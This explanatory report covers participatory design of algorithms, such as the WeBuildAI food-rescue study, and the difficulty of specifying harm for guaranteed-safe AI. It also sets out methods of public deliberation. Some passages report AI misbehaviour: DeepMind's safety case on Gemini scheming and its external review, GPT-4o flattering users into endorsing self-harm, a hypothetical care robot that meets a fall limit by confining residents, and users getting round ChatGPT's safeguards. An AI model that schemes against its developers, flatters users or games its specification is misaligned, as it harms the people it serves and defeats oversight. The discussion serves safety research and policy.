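The fullest attempt to let people design such a system themselves took place at 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Shops and caterers call the charity when they have surplus food. Staff choose an organisation to receive it, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and volunteers deliver it. On a busy day each member of staff had to place more than 100 donations. They often chose whichever organisation was convenient, and 20 percent of the organisations ended up with 70 percent of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to reduce the work and spread the food more evenly.

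In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) asked a food charity's staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors to design a system for deciding where donated food should go. The main question was how far volunteers should drive to reach people in greater need. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest organisation would save driving but leave poorer districts with less. The study involved 23 participants over a year (counting a couple who worked together as one), and 15 completed every individual session.

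The researchers chose the factors that people had mentioned most often in earlier interviews and for which reliable data existed. These were travel time, the poverty rate, household income, access to fresh food, the size of the organisation, the type of food, how recently the organisation had received a donation and how many it had received in the last three months.

Participants began by looking at random pairs of imaginary organisations and choosing which should get the food. Each answered 40 to 50 of these questions in an hour. The researchers assumed that a person gives every possible recipient a score of this form:

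score = (weight 1 × factor 1) + (weight 2 × factor 2) + …

People are not perfectly consistent, so the method assumes that their judgements vary around this score. A participant will usually choose the recipient with the higher score, and more reliably when the gap is large. The computer then searches for the weights that best fit the person's choices. If someone keeps sending food to poor but distant districts, poverty will get a large weight and travel time a small one.

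In a later session, participants wrote their own rules by giving points to each factor, and 13 of them then answered another 50 to 100 pairs so the researchers could retrain their models. Finally, participants saw both models side by side, labelled only X and Y, along with the cases where the two disagreed. Ten chose the model learned from their answers and five chose the one they had written.

The method people used seems to have affected what they said they valued. One member of staff gave more weight to poverty and income when she wrote rules, but to travel time when she compared pairs, because the pairs made her think about daily operations. She kept the model based on the pairs. A man from a recipient organisation preferred his written rules, even though they matched only 76 percent of his answers to new questions and the learned model matched 90 percent, because he thought policy should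 come from principles rather than individual cases. Neither was obviously mistaken, so a designer who offers people only one of these methods influences the result.

When a donation arrives, the computer uses each person's model to rank all the possible recipients, and the ranking serves as that person's vote. It then combines the votes by the Borda rule. A voter's last choice gets no points, the next-to-last gets one, and so on up. If one of two voters ranks three recipients A, B, C and the other ranks them B, C, A, then A gets 2 + 0 = 2 points, B gets 1 + 2 = 3 and C gets 0 + 1 = 1, so B wins. The rule is simple and tolerates errors in the estimated preferences fairly well, though no voting rule is free of paradoxes.

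All but one participant wanted some groups' votes to count more than others'. On average, they gave staff 46 percent of the votes, recipient organisations 24 percent, volunteers 19 percent and donors 11 percent. Even the donors thought donors should have little say, since their involvement ends when the food leaves the building. The software shows the 12 highest-scoring organisations and how each group ranked them, and a staff member makes the final choice.

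Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on records of 1,760 donations from 2018. Under the staff's decisions, the half of the organisations that received least got about 5 percent of the donations, compared with about 20 percent under the algorithm. The algorithm would also have sent food to somewhat poorer areas and cut the median journey from 6.15 miles to 5.5. The simulation applied only some of the limits staff work under, so the gains in practice might be smaller. The researchers compared the algorithm only with the staff's decisions and with random choice. An algorithm they had designed on their own might have done equally well, so the test can't show that participation improved the outcome.

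The evidence about people's attitudes is more directly relevant to participation. Everyone interviewed said that the charity's openness to different groups made them see the algorithm and the charity as fairer and more trustworthy. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, though she still considered the algorithm fair. Staff also learned that many volunteers cared less about travel time than staff had expected. The interviewers came from the team that had built the system, which may have made some participants polite.

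The people who eat the food took no part. Lee and colleagues explain that these people generally knew nothing about how the charity worked, and that for privacy reasons it had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. Almost all the participants were white. These gaps are serious because one reason to involve affected people is that they notice what others miss. For example, a pantry's manager may know that her clients are poor but not that many of them can't cook the food they receive.

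### Drawing the problem before designing the model

The participants in Pittsburgh could change the weights, but the charity and the researchers had already decided the system's purpose and which factors it would consider. Martin and colleagues propose involving people earlier, through a method called community-based system dynamics. People who live with a problem diagram its causes, and how its effects feed back into them, before anyone decides what a model should predict. The method also aims to teach them to use these tools on their own, so that they do more than supply facts for someone else's diagram.

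The first step is usually a causal loop diagram, in which arrows connect things that influence one another. A plus sign on an arrow means that the two things move in the same direction, and a minus sign means that they move in opposite directions. In the paper's lending example, repayments raise a group's average credit score and defaults lower it. A higher score brings the group more loans, and so more borrowers who will either repay or default. A lender's records from a single year would not show this loop. They might show that few people in a district have good credit, but not that this is partly because lenders have been turning people away.

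The group can then draw a stock-and-flow diagram, which is precise enough for a computer to simulate. A stock is a quantity that can grow or shrink, such as the number of borrowers, and a flow is the rate at which it does so, such as the number of people who take out or pay off loans each year. The group also has to decide where the diagram ends. In the lending example, borrowers who default leave the model, on the assumption that they have no further effect on it. Someone whose brother lost his home after a default might object to that assumption, and she can point to the exact part of the diagram she disagrees with.

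In the health-care case, the developers had in effect assumed that only illness affects spending. A patient who had gone without treatment could have pointed out that access to a doctor affects it too. *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (2020) also suggests that communities should learn to define and negotiate what fairness means in their own setting, since developers can't look it up.

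Practitioners have used the method in work on public health, food supplies and mental health, but Martin and colleagues report no trial of it in a machine-learning project. Even after a diagram has helped everyone agree that illness, access and spending are different things, somebody still has to decide which of them the program will predict, and the developers may take over again at that point.

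Recent work on participation supports involving people early, but gives little evidence that developers do so. *ONION* (2025), a paper on designing databases with the people they concern, draws on Quimby and Beresford's account, in which people have more influence the earlier they join. *The Right to AI* (2025) compares nine participatory projects and concludes that early involvement can reveal cultural or ethical problems before they become entrenched. Yet *Proto-ML* (2026), which describes how companies develop machine-learning prototypes, lists business and subject-matter experts as examples of the non-technical people who shape the problem definition. Those experts may well know that cost is a poor measure of illness, but they are less likely to include anyone the system will turn down.

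Language models could make it easier to involve people early, or they could undermine that involvement. *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (2026) divides participatory modelling into seven components. It proposes using a language model to help with the initial description of the problem, which is part of the first three components (setting the scope, setting goals and formulating the model). A draft description gives people something to correct, but it may also settle what will be discussed before they join.

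An outside assessor could check whether participation had any effect. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) sets out criteria for grading how much of the relevant stakeholders' input made it into the final problem formulation. The criteria also call for developers to explore the implications of different formulations before choosing one. This would have been useful for the health-care program, since training it on a second target would have exposed the problem. But a company could get a good grade for involving stakeholders by keeping its list of relevant stakeholders short.

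### Can people decide that nobody should build it?

Some problems don't call for an algorithm. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, give predictive policing as an example, because a more accurate forecast of crime would not address many of the ethical objections to the criminal legal system. They list two warning signs: a characteristic such as ethnic origin influences almost every piece of information the system would use, and earlier attempts to remove a bias failed because people changed their behaviour in response. They argue that in such cases an algorithm would cover up a problem that needs more fundamental change.

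A participatory process can reach this answer only if the organisers allow the question. The charity 412 Food Rescue had decided that it wanted an algorithm before the researchers recruited anyone, and no session offered participants the choice of hiring another member of staff. Martin and colleagues complain that machine learning is often "the pre-chosen intervention method", but they present their own method as a way to design fairer machine-learning systems. In principle, their method could lead to a different kind of solution. A group that mapped why ill people miss out on care might decide to spend the money on transport to clinics, but a software company that had paid for the workshops would have little reason to welcome that result.

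People sometimes reject what developers propose. *Participatory AI* (2025), a set of case studies in the Scandinavian tradition of designing technology with its users, describes a project called Wikinsert whose participants explicitly rejected automation, so the developers did not build features that nobody wanted. In another case, farmers found a start-up's probabilistic weather maps hard to reconcile with the less accurate maps they were used to, and the company changed the design before release. In both cases people changed what the developers built, which is easier for an organisation to accept than a decision to abandon the whole project.

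People often reject a system only after it has been built. Lee and colleagues mention software that Boston commissioned to schedule school start times. Its developers had tried to reduce racial disparities, but they overlooked other things that mattered to families, and the city dropped the plan after residents objected. Asking residents at the start would have been cheaper and would have let them compare the software with other ways of reducing those disparities.

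Refusing to build an AI system isn't always the safer choice, because the existing arrangement may be worse. Without an algorithm, staff at the food charity would have kept choosing recipients from memory, which tended to favour the organisations they had helped most recently.

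## Why is it hard to say what counts as harm before building a guarantee?

After people agree to build an AI system and choose what it should do, someone has to say which results would count as harm. Many developers leave part of this open and fix problems as users report them. A developer who wants to give a guarantee can't do that, because they have to state exactly what they are proving before they can prove it.

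### The three parts of a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of methods for giving such proofs, each with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right, and produces a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

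One example is an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Biologists order DNA for harmless research, but someone could also order the parts of a deadly virus. The world model would relate each DNA sequence to the diseases it could cause. The specification would set the highest acceptable risk that someone could use a sequence to damage human health. The verifier would check each order against that limit.

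Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs because testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridge-building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. A better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 percent a decade.

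The world model may be wrong, but a developer can account for this when calculating how safe the system is. Suppose a system acts in steps, and the chance that the model is wrong at any one step is at most ε. If the verifier proves that the system is safe for n steps according to the model, its probability of being safe in reality is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 1-in-1,000 chance of error at each of 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only about 37 percent, so the developer knows that the model needs more work.

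An error in the specification is harder to notice. The DNA specification covers human health but not farm animals. If someone orders the DNA of a virus that kills cattle but can't infect people, the world model may correctly predict that cattle will die, and the verifier will still approve the order. As with the insulin pump, the proof will be correct even though the specification leaves out a danger.

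A developer who is unsure which specification is correct can use several at once, or give each a probability. But somebody still has to write them, and a harm that nobody has thought of will be missing from all of them. Partly for this reason, the definition of guaranteed safe AI requires the specification to express society's criteria for acceptable risk, which "should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". Dalrymple and colleagues concentrate on the technical work and do not set out how people should deliberate.

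One scale ranks specifications from 0, meaning no specification, to 7, meaning one that covers everything people might want in every context. Level 3 consists of hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to express formally, and engineers already write such rules routinely. Specifying anything much broader is hard because the word "safe" is vague, harms depend on context and often appear late, people disagree about what they want, and a system can satisfy a precise rule while defeating its purpose.

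### "Safe" is a vague word

Talking to a companion chatbot for an hour a day probably does an adult no harm, and sixteen hours a day almost certainly does, but no particular minute separates the two. Philosophers call this kind of puzzle the sorites paradox. Their usual example is a heap of sand: removing one grain never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing enough of them does.

Dobbe and colleagues describe three philosophical accounts of vagueness and connect each with an approach to AI. Some philosophers hold that a vague term has a sharp boundary, but we don't know where it is. If they are right, more information would help. Many AI researchers try to learn what people value by observing their choices, but a man who talks to a chatbot for nine hours a day may wish he didn't. Dobbe and colleagues add that some behaviour is hard to observe, and that observing it may amount to surveillance.

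Other philosophers hold that no fact settles where the boundary lies. People who take this view of AI often believe human values are too varied to measure on one scale, and some reject certain systems outright, as critics of facial recognition have done. Dobbe and colleagues doubt that rejecting a system can lead to a better arrangement unless people can also say what they want instead.

Some philosophers hold that a word means what a community agrees it means. This idea fits the work of AI researchers who write precise definitions of fairness and build tools to test for them. A definition that satisfies the researchers may still mean little to the people their system affects, in which case somebody has to settle the disagreement later.

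A vague concept can still be specified. Adulthood is vague, for example, and countries define it by setting a legal age. An engineer can also draw the line well inside the safe region, for instance by making the chatbot end every conversation after half an hour. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss such conservative specifications, which are sufficient for safety but stricter than necessary. But this limit would also cut off people the chatbot was helping, so somebody has to judge how much help is worth giving up.

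### Harms depend on context and appear late

Dalrymple and colleagues include a formal definition of harm in an appendix, and it shows how much a specification has to take from its context. Every outcome gets a utility between 0 and 1, where higher is better. There is also a default utility, which represents what people would normally expect in that situation. An event harms someone if two conditions hold:

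- The event led to an outcome whose utility is below the default.
- A different event would have led to an outcome with a higher utility.

Suppose a hospital's scheduling program gives a patient an appointment in six weeks, with a utility of 0.6, when it could have given her one next week, with a utility of 0.9. If patients normally wait eight weeks, the default utility might be 0.5, and the program has not harmed her. If the hospital promises everyone an appointment within two weeks, the default might be 0.8, and the program has harmed her, even though her wait is the same.

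Somebody has to decide what patients are entitled to expect before the default can be set. If the default were whatever service is usual, people who have always had poor service would count as unharmed when they get more of it. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and admit that applying it in a complex world model would be a challenge, "to put it mildly".

Context also changes after a system goes into use, sometimes because of the system. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to step in, its makers might estimate that it fails less than once in a million miles. But other drivers may behave more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them, which would invalidate the estimate.

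Some harms are hard to specify in advance because nobody has seen them yet. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests reportedly failed to detect that a version of GPT-4o flattered users so much that it endorsed unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. Dobbe and colleagues observe that AI systems in new settings can cause new kinds of harm that don't fit the standard definitions. They want people to be able to object to a system and to stop using it, so that developers hear about such harms. The ability to object matters more when someone's employer or hospital has chosen the system, because it is then difficult to stop using it.

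Older industries treat safety as work that continues throughout a system's life. In 1965 the British nuclear industry formally adopted the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, stress that a safety case should cover a system from early development until its owners retire it. They say researchers who write safety cases for advanced AI concentrate too much on the moment of release. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and not just because test planes didn't crash.

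Developers who followed this approach would have to revisit their list of harms after release. A proof based on the old list would not cover any harms they added, so they would have to run the verifier again and might find that the system fails.

### People disagree about what they want

Even when people understand a harm and agree on the facts, they may want different things. The philosopher Ruth Chang describes a hard choice as one between two options that matter to a similar degree but are so different in kind that neither is better and the two aren't equally good. Dobbe and colleagues extend her idea from one person's decisions to groups of people with different interests, where the result also depends on who has power.

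Choosing what makes a screening tool fair is a choice of this kind, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a tool screens two groups of 1,000 people for a disease, which 500 people have in group A and 200 have in group B. Its developers want it to work equally well for both groups, and they check two things. The tool finds 80 percent of the ill people in each group, and 80 percent of the people it flags in each group really are ill. The rest follows:

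| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people the tool flags | 80% of 500 = 400 | 80% of 200 = 160 |
| Everyone the tool flags | 400 ÷ 0.8 = 500 | 160 ÷ 0.8 = 200 |
| Healthy people it flags by mistake | 500 − 400 = 100 | 200 − 160 = 40 |
| All healthy people | 500 | 800 |
| Share of healthy people it flags by mistake | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 40 ÷ 800 = 5% |

A healthy person in group A is four times as likely to get a false alarm as one in group B. A negative result is also less reliable in group A, where 20 percent of the people the tool doesn't flag are ill (100 of 500), compared with 5 percent in group B (40 of 800).

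The same thing happens with other numbers. Let p be the share of a group that is ill, s the share of ill people the tool finds, and v the share of flagged people who are ill. In a group of N people, the tool correctly flags s × p × N of them. For every correct flag it makes (1 − v) ÷ v mistakes, and there are (1 − p) × N healthy people. Dividing the mistakes by the number of healthy people gives the false-alarm rate:

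false-alarm rate = s × (1 − v) ÷ v × p ÷ (1 − p)

The developers have made s and v equal in the two groups, so any difference in false-alarm rates must come from p ÷ (1 − p), which is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B. When the groups have different rates of illness, the false-alarm rates can match only if the tool never makes a false alarm or never finds anyone who is ill.

The developers could make the false-alarm rates equal by giving up one of the other two equalities. If they accept a rate of 20 percent in group B and still find 160 ill people there, the tool will also flag 160 healthy people, so only half of those it flags will be ill. If they instead cut the rate in group A to 5 percent and keep v at 80 percent, the tool can flag only 25 healthy people and 100 ill ones there, so it will miss 400 of the 500 ill people. A more accurate tool could avoid missing so many, but a flag would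 still mean different things in the two groups. If the tool found 400 ill people in group A with only 25 false alarms, 94 percent of those flagged would be ill, compared with 80 percent in group B.

The algebra proves that the developers can't have all three equalities, but it doesn't show which to give up. That depends on what happens to the people the tool flags. If they get a cheap and painless second test, a false alarm does little damage, and finding the disease probably matters most. But if the same numbers described a tool that predicts which parents will neglect their children, and social workers investigated every family it flagged, a false alarm could be terrible for a family. Parents in group A who don't neglect their children would then have good reason to complain, though a social worker might still insist that a flag should mean the same thing for every group.

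The calculation also assumes that the number of true cases is known. A blood test may establish who is ill, but official records of neglect depend partly on which families the authorities already watch. People may therefore disagree about the figures used in the formula as well as the resulting choice.

### A system can satisfy the rule and defeat its purpose

A developer who can't define a harm may use a proxy that is easier to measure and usually accompanies the harm. The hospital software that predicted cost rather than illness used a poor proxy from the start, but even a good proxy can fail once a system starts to optimize for it. This is Goodhart's law, which dates from 1975 and is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

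Suppose a care home buys a robot to look after its residents, and the specification allows no more than one fall a month. A low number of falls is usually a sign of good care, but the robot could meet the limit by keeping everyone in their chairs. The residents would grow weak and miserable, and a proof that the robot meets the specification would still be correct. The manager could add a rule that each resident must walk for 20 minutes a day, but the robot might then wake people at three in the morning, when the corridors are empty. Each new rule closes one gap, but a system that is better at planning will also be better at finding the remaining ones. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that the specification for such a system may need to be highly accurate.

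Dalrymple and colleagues require limits that a system can meet in full, instead of quantities for it to maximise or minimise without end, because a system that has met its limit gains nothing by going further. Such limits help, since a robot that had to make falls as rare as possible would have even more reason to restrain people. However, a robot could still meet a fixed limit on falls by confining people to chairs.

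Developers can also try to learn the specification from data about people's choices, but most such data fit more than one account of what people want, even when there is a lot of it. If the residents rarely ask to go outside, they may dislike the cold, or they may have learned that nobody will take them. The learned specification is also usually impossible to read, so a resident's daughter couldn't object to anything in it.

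### Who says what "severe harm" means?

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The company claimed that a model would need to be as good at stealth as the most skilled humans, and have a basic awareness of its own situation, to cause such harm. Its tests suggested that Gemini was not capable enough.

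*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the safety case did not define "severe harm". In another paper, DeepMind had described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". A fatal self-driving car crash would not qualify, because ordinary cars regularly kill people, while human extinction clearly would. DeepMind left everything in between for society to decide.

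People who favour public dialogue would agree that this is a question for society, but society had not answered it. The reviewers couldn't assess the claim without knowing what it meant. They argued that, until there is a consensus, DeepMind has to say what scale of harm its safety case covers. To continue the review, they wrote their own definition, which counted a single incident as severe if it cost more than $1 billion, killed more than 100 people or caused thousands of casualties.

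The definition of severe harm affects one of the reviewers' own arguments. DeepMind had claimed that people who work under normal oversight can't cause severe harm, so an AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers replied with two accidents that involved no stealth. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. Only the CrowdStrike accident passes the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. If severe harm meant a million deaths, neither accident would count against DeepMind's claim.

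Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide whether to release the model or had published it only as research, so the missing definition doesn't show that the company released the model carelessly. The reviewers also worried that the safety case's conclusion might not hold for long. A model that understands its situation and plans well is more useful to customers, so developers are working to add some of the abilities whose absence was supposed to make Gemini safe.

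Researchers can also leave the definition of harm open on purpose. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a system called the Predictor, which estimates how likely statements are to be true. Its training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail checks how much doing so would raise the odds of a specified harm, H, compared with withholding it. If the increase is too large, the system gives no prediction.

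Bengio and colleagues then prove, under certain assumptions, a limit on the chance that training will produce a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would still cause H too often behind this guardrail:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

All possible Predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most 1 in 10,000.

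The proof takes H and the acceptable level of risk as given, so the designers must supply both. C and R depend on these choices. The argument also applies only to harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. The guarantee doesn't cover a modest mistake about a drug dose, even though it could kill a patient, or deliberate misuse of an honest Predictor.

The designers also could not rely on the Predictor to make the value judgement for them. In training, the Predictor receives a contested moral claim as a report that somebody made it, such as "this person said that torture is wrong". Bengio and colleagues say there is no guarantee that the Predictor will arrive at moral truth.

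Where people do set thresholds, the numbers vary widely. Barrett and colleagues based their definition on a British government scale and on New York's RAISE Act, a law on advanced AI (for which they relied on Wikipedia):

| Source of the threshold | Term | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, as the reviewers report it | Catastrophic | More than 50 deaths or severe injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage |
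| UK National Protective Security Authority | Severe | 101 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties | Billions of pounds |
| Barrett and colleagues | Severe | More than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties | More than $1 billion |
| Google DeepMind | Severe | No figure | No figure |
| Bengio and colleagues | Harmful event H | For the designers to supply | For the designers to supply |

Suppose an AI system caused an accident that killed 60 people and did little other damage. The accident would be catastrophic under the RAISE Act but not severe by the reviewers' definition. It would be "substantial" on the 2026 Delphi study's scale, which reserved "catastrophic" for more than a million deaths or $100 billion. A company could therefore truthfully say its system was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and a reader with a different threshold in mind would misunderstand the claim.

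Each pair of thresholds also implies an exchange rate between lives and money. The reviewers treat 100 deaths as equivalent to a loss of $1 billion, or $10 million per death. The Delphi scale treats a million deaths as equivalent to a loss of $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. The researchers probably chose round numbers for convenience and did not intend to put a price on life. But anyone who used these thresholds to decide which dangers to prevent first would still be applying the rates, which differ by a factor of 100.

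The reviewers' threshold, like the two they drew on, applies to a single incident. DeepMind also excludes any harm that happens regularly. These limits make sense for a safety case about sudden disasters, but they leave out harms that build up across many people, such as hospital software that keeps giving sick patients too little help. Together, such harms could cause far more than 100 deaths without any one incident reaching the threshold.

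### What engineers can specify now

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that these difficulties are serious but no reason to wait. Engineers already write specifications for narrow tasks, such as keeping a drone inside a safe region or making sure a robot avoids collisions. Other useful guarantees would also need only simple specifications, for example that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials, that a DNA synthesis machine can't make certain pathogens, or that AI chips stop working outside a permitted area or after a set time.

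Hardly anyone wants strangers to be able to synthesize the smallpox virus, so developers don't need to consult a citizens' panel before guarding against it. This is a good answer to the strongest argument for dialogue, that nobody can build a useful guarantee until people have agreed on what counts as harm. Partial guarantees are also valuable when they add protection on top of tests and monitoring.

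Engineers can sometimes avoid a difficult definition by writing the specification for the whole system. It is hard to define formally what it means for a camera to recognise a pedestrian correctly, but much easier to say that a car must not hit one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving a self-driving car ranked rules for the conditions its designers planned for and a smaller set of core rules for everything else.

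They also point out that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should do or avoid. A developer who trains a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers also makes choices about harm, but these are harder for outsiders to see. When a developer writes a specification, regulators and the public can read and challenge it. AI systems could find cases where two proposed specifications give different answers, so that people could discuss those cases instead of formulas.

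Even narrow guarantees involve value judgments. Somebody has to decide which pathogens the DNA machine should refuse to make, and a long list could block vaccine researchers as well as terrorists. A guaranteed off switch, popular in the AI Policy Institute's poll, could be dangerous in a moving car. Dalrymple and colleagues would therefore add a trustworthy backup system to bring the car to a safe state after the main controller shuts down. Its designers would still have to decide what counts as safe, for instance whether the car should stop at once in a motorway lane or continue to the hard shoulder.

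## How is such a dialogue run?

Suppose the designers of a self-driving car want the public to help decide what the car should do when its main controller shuts down on a motorway. They have to frame a question, recruit people, brief them, run a discussion, record it, rank the suggestions and report back. A choice at any of these steps can change the answer. They also have to pick a format, which limits what they can learn.

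### What each format can and can't produce

| Format | What participants do | What it can produce | What it can't produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitated workshop | Invited people talk through a problem with a trained host | Detailed experiences and new concerns | An estimate of how many people share a view |
| Citizens' jury or assembly | People chosen by lot (a dozen or two for a jury, often 100 or more for an assembly) question experts and write recommendations | Recommendations with reasons | Quick or cheap answers |
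| Deliberative poll | A representative sample answers a survey, studies and discusses the subject, and answers the survey again | Percentages before and after | New proposals |
| Wiki survey | People choose between pairs of ideas and add their own | A ranked list of ideas | The reasons behind the ranking |
| Polis | People vote on short statements and add their own, and software groups those who vote alike | A map of opinion groups, and statements they all support | A choice between two popular statements |
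| Scenario writing | People write stories about how a system might be used and what could follow | Chains of events that nobody had considered | Probabilities, or a measure of support |

Small groups can discuss a subject thoroughly but include few people, while mass consultations reach many people but gather less from each. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, calls this the central structural problem of public deliberation. According to *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), in-person assemblies often have room for only 100 to 200 people and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

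Organisers also have to choose between measuring opinions and discovering new ones. A deliberative poll can measure change only if people answer the same questions twice, so the organisers must fix the wording before any participant speaks. Reber (2025) complains in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* that such polls amount to an interactive survey, because participants can't write proposals together. Workshops and scenario writing are better suited to discovery than to measurement. A story about a car that stops in a tunnel and blocks an ambulance may alert the designers to a real danger, but they can't judge from one person's story how likely it is or how many people would worry about it.

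Some organisers combine formats. In Taiwan in 2023, the organisers of a consultation on generative AI used Polis to find out where opinions differed, then built workshops around the results.

### From the question to the report

The designers could ask whether the car should stop at once or continue to the hard shoulder. They would get a clear result, but a participant who wanted the car to slow down while a remote operator took over would have no way to say so. Closed questions can hide many such views. *Wiki surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2012) describes an experiment on what people value in a job. Virtually all respondents picked one of the five answers when offered a list, but nearly 60 percent gave an answer outside those five when respondents could answer freely.

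The most important choice at this step is therefore whether participants may change the question. The Danish lay panels wrote their own questions. Meta, which organised a 2025 forum on AI glasses, reports that participants there discussed questions set for them, including who should decide the rules for the technology. Organisers can also fix the topics and then ask participants what is missing. Canada's GEN(Z)AI youth forums of 2025 and 2026 covered four topics, and their *Report on the Online Participation* has a chapter on other AI topics that deserve more attention.

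Next, the designers have to decide whether to let anyone join or to select people by lot. Open recruitment brings in people who care about the subject, but campaigners can also turn up in large numbers. Selection by lot represents the population better if the group is big enough. A group of 14 drawn at random has a 49 percent chance (0.95¹⁴) of including nobody from a minority that makes up 5 percent of the population. This is one reason to pick a varied panel from volunteers, as the Danish Board of Technology did.

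Larger samples can still be too small for some purposes. In *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab reports on a deliberative poll about AI laws that it held in October 2025 with 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. Even a perfectly random sample of 52 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is too large to reliably distinguish a narrow majority from a minority.

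Participants then need a briefing, and whoever writes it has a lot of influence. A briefing for the car designers could be accurate and still steer people, for example by giving the number of crashes involving stationary cars but not the number involving cars that drift across lanes. The Lab asks outsiders to check its materials for balance and accuracy. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, the outsiders for a November 2025 forum on AI agents included academics and non-profit organisations, some of whom also answered participants' questions as expert panellists. Something the reviewers all overlook may therefore go unnoticed both when the materials are checked and when participants ask questions. Letting participants choose some of the experts, as the Danish panels did, would give them another way to find it.

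*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Lab's online platform manages speaking time in video discussions, typically among 5 to 12 people. Anyone who wants to speak joins a visible queue and gets up to 45 seconds before the next person's turn. The group can vote to move on, and at the end it drafts and ranks questions for a panel of experts. The time limit stops one person from dominating, but 45 seconds is little time to explain how a computer's decision cost someone a benefit payment.

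Organisers have to decide whether to keep disagreements in the record of the results. A panel that wants wording everyone can accept may settle on "the car should stop as safely as possible", which is no use to an engineer. A poll records how many people disagreed, but their reasons stay in the transcripts. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) introduces and tests a process in which software looks for points of consensus and the language model GPT-4 turns them into draft policy clauses. Experts and the public then revise the draft before a final vote.

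To set priorities, organisers can ask people to rate each proposal separately or, as in a wiki survey, make them choose between proposals. People who rate proposals separately can support ones that conflict. After the forum on AI glasses, 68 percent of participants wanted people to decide for themselves how to use the glasses in public, and 39 percent wanted governments to decide. These figures add up to 107 percent, so at least 7 percent of participants supported both.

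Finally, the organisers report back, and the main choice is whether the decision-maker must respond to the recommendations. Meta promises periodic updates on how its forums affect its decisions, which leaves it free to choose what to report. How an organisation presents a decision also seems to affect whether people accept it. In an experiment by Fulay and colleagues, 181 online workers saw decisions on policies such as the minimum wage that went against their stated preferences. Those who could explore other participants' views and hear about the experiences behind them rated the process as more legitimate.

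### How a wiki survey scores ideas

Salganik and Levy invented the wiki survey and built a website, All Our Ideas, where anyone can run one. In their main example, the New York City Mayor's Office asked residents in October 2010 which of two ideas was better for creating "a greener, greater New York City". Residents could answer as many questions as they liked and add their own ideas. The website chose the pairs, favouring those with few votes so that new ideas could catch up. Under its basic rule, a pair with no votes was ten times as likely to appear as a pair with nine votes.

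In the original method, a computer first estimates how much each respondent values each idea. If a respondent values idea A at θ_A and idea B at θ_B, the chance that she picks A over B is Φ(θ_A − θ_B), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A difference of 0 gives a 50 percent chance, a difference of 1 about 84 percent, and a difference of −1 about 16 percent. The computer looks for the values that best fit the votes. Most respondents never see most of the ideas, so it estimates the missing values partly from other people's votes.

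The score of an idea is the estimated chance, out of 100, that it would beat a randomly chosen idea for a randomly chosen respondent. With J respondents and K ideas, the formula is:

score of idea i = 100 × (sum of Φ(θ_j,i − θ_j,k) over every respondent j and every other idea k) ÷ (J × (K − 1))

Suppose there are two respondents and three ideas. The first respondent values A at 1, B at 0 and C at −1, so for her A beats B with probability 0.84 and C with probability 0.98. The second values A at 0, B at 1 and C at 0, so the corresponding probabilities are 0.16 and 0.50. The average of the four probabilities is 0.62, so A scores 62.

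A simpler description is that the score is the percentage of contests an idea has won. This is close to what respondents see on the website, which has to update the scores instantly, while the full calculation takes many hours. The website uses this formula:

displayed score = 100 × (wins + 1) ÷ (wins + losses + 2)

The added 1 and 2 keep the score from jumping to extremes. A new idea starts at 50, and an idea that has won its only contest scores 67 instead of 100. In New York, and in a similar survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the two kinds of score correlated at about 0.95.

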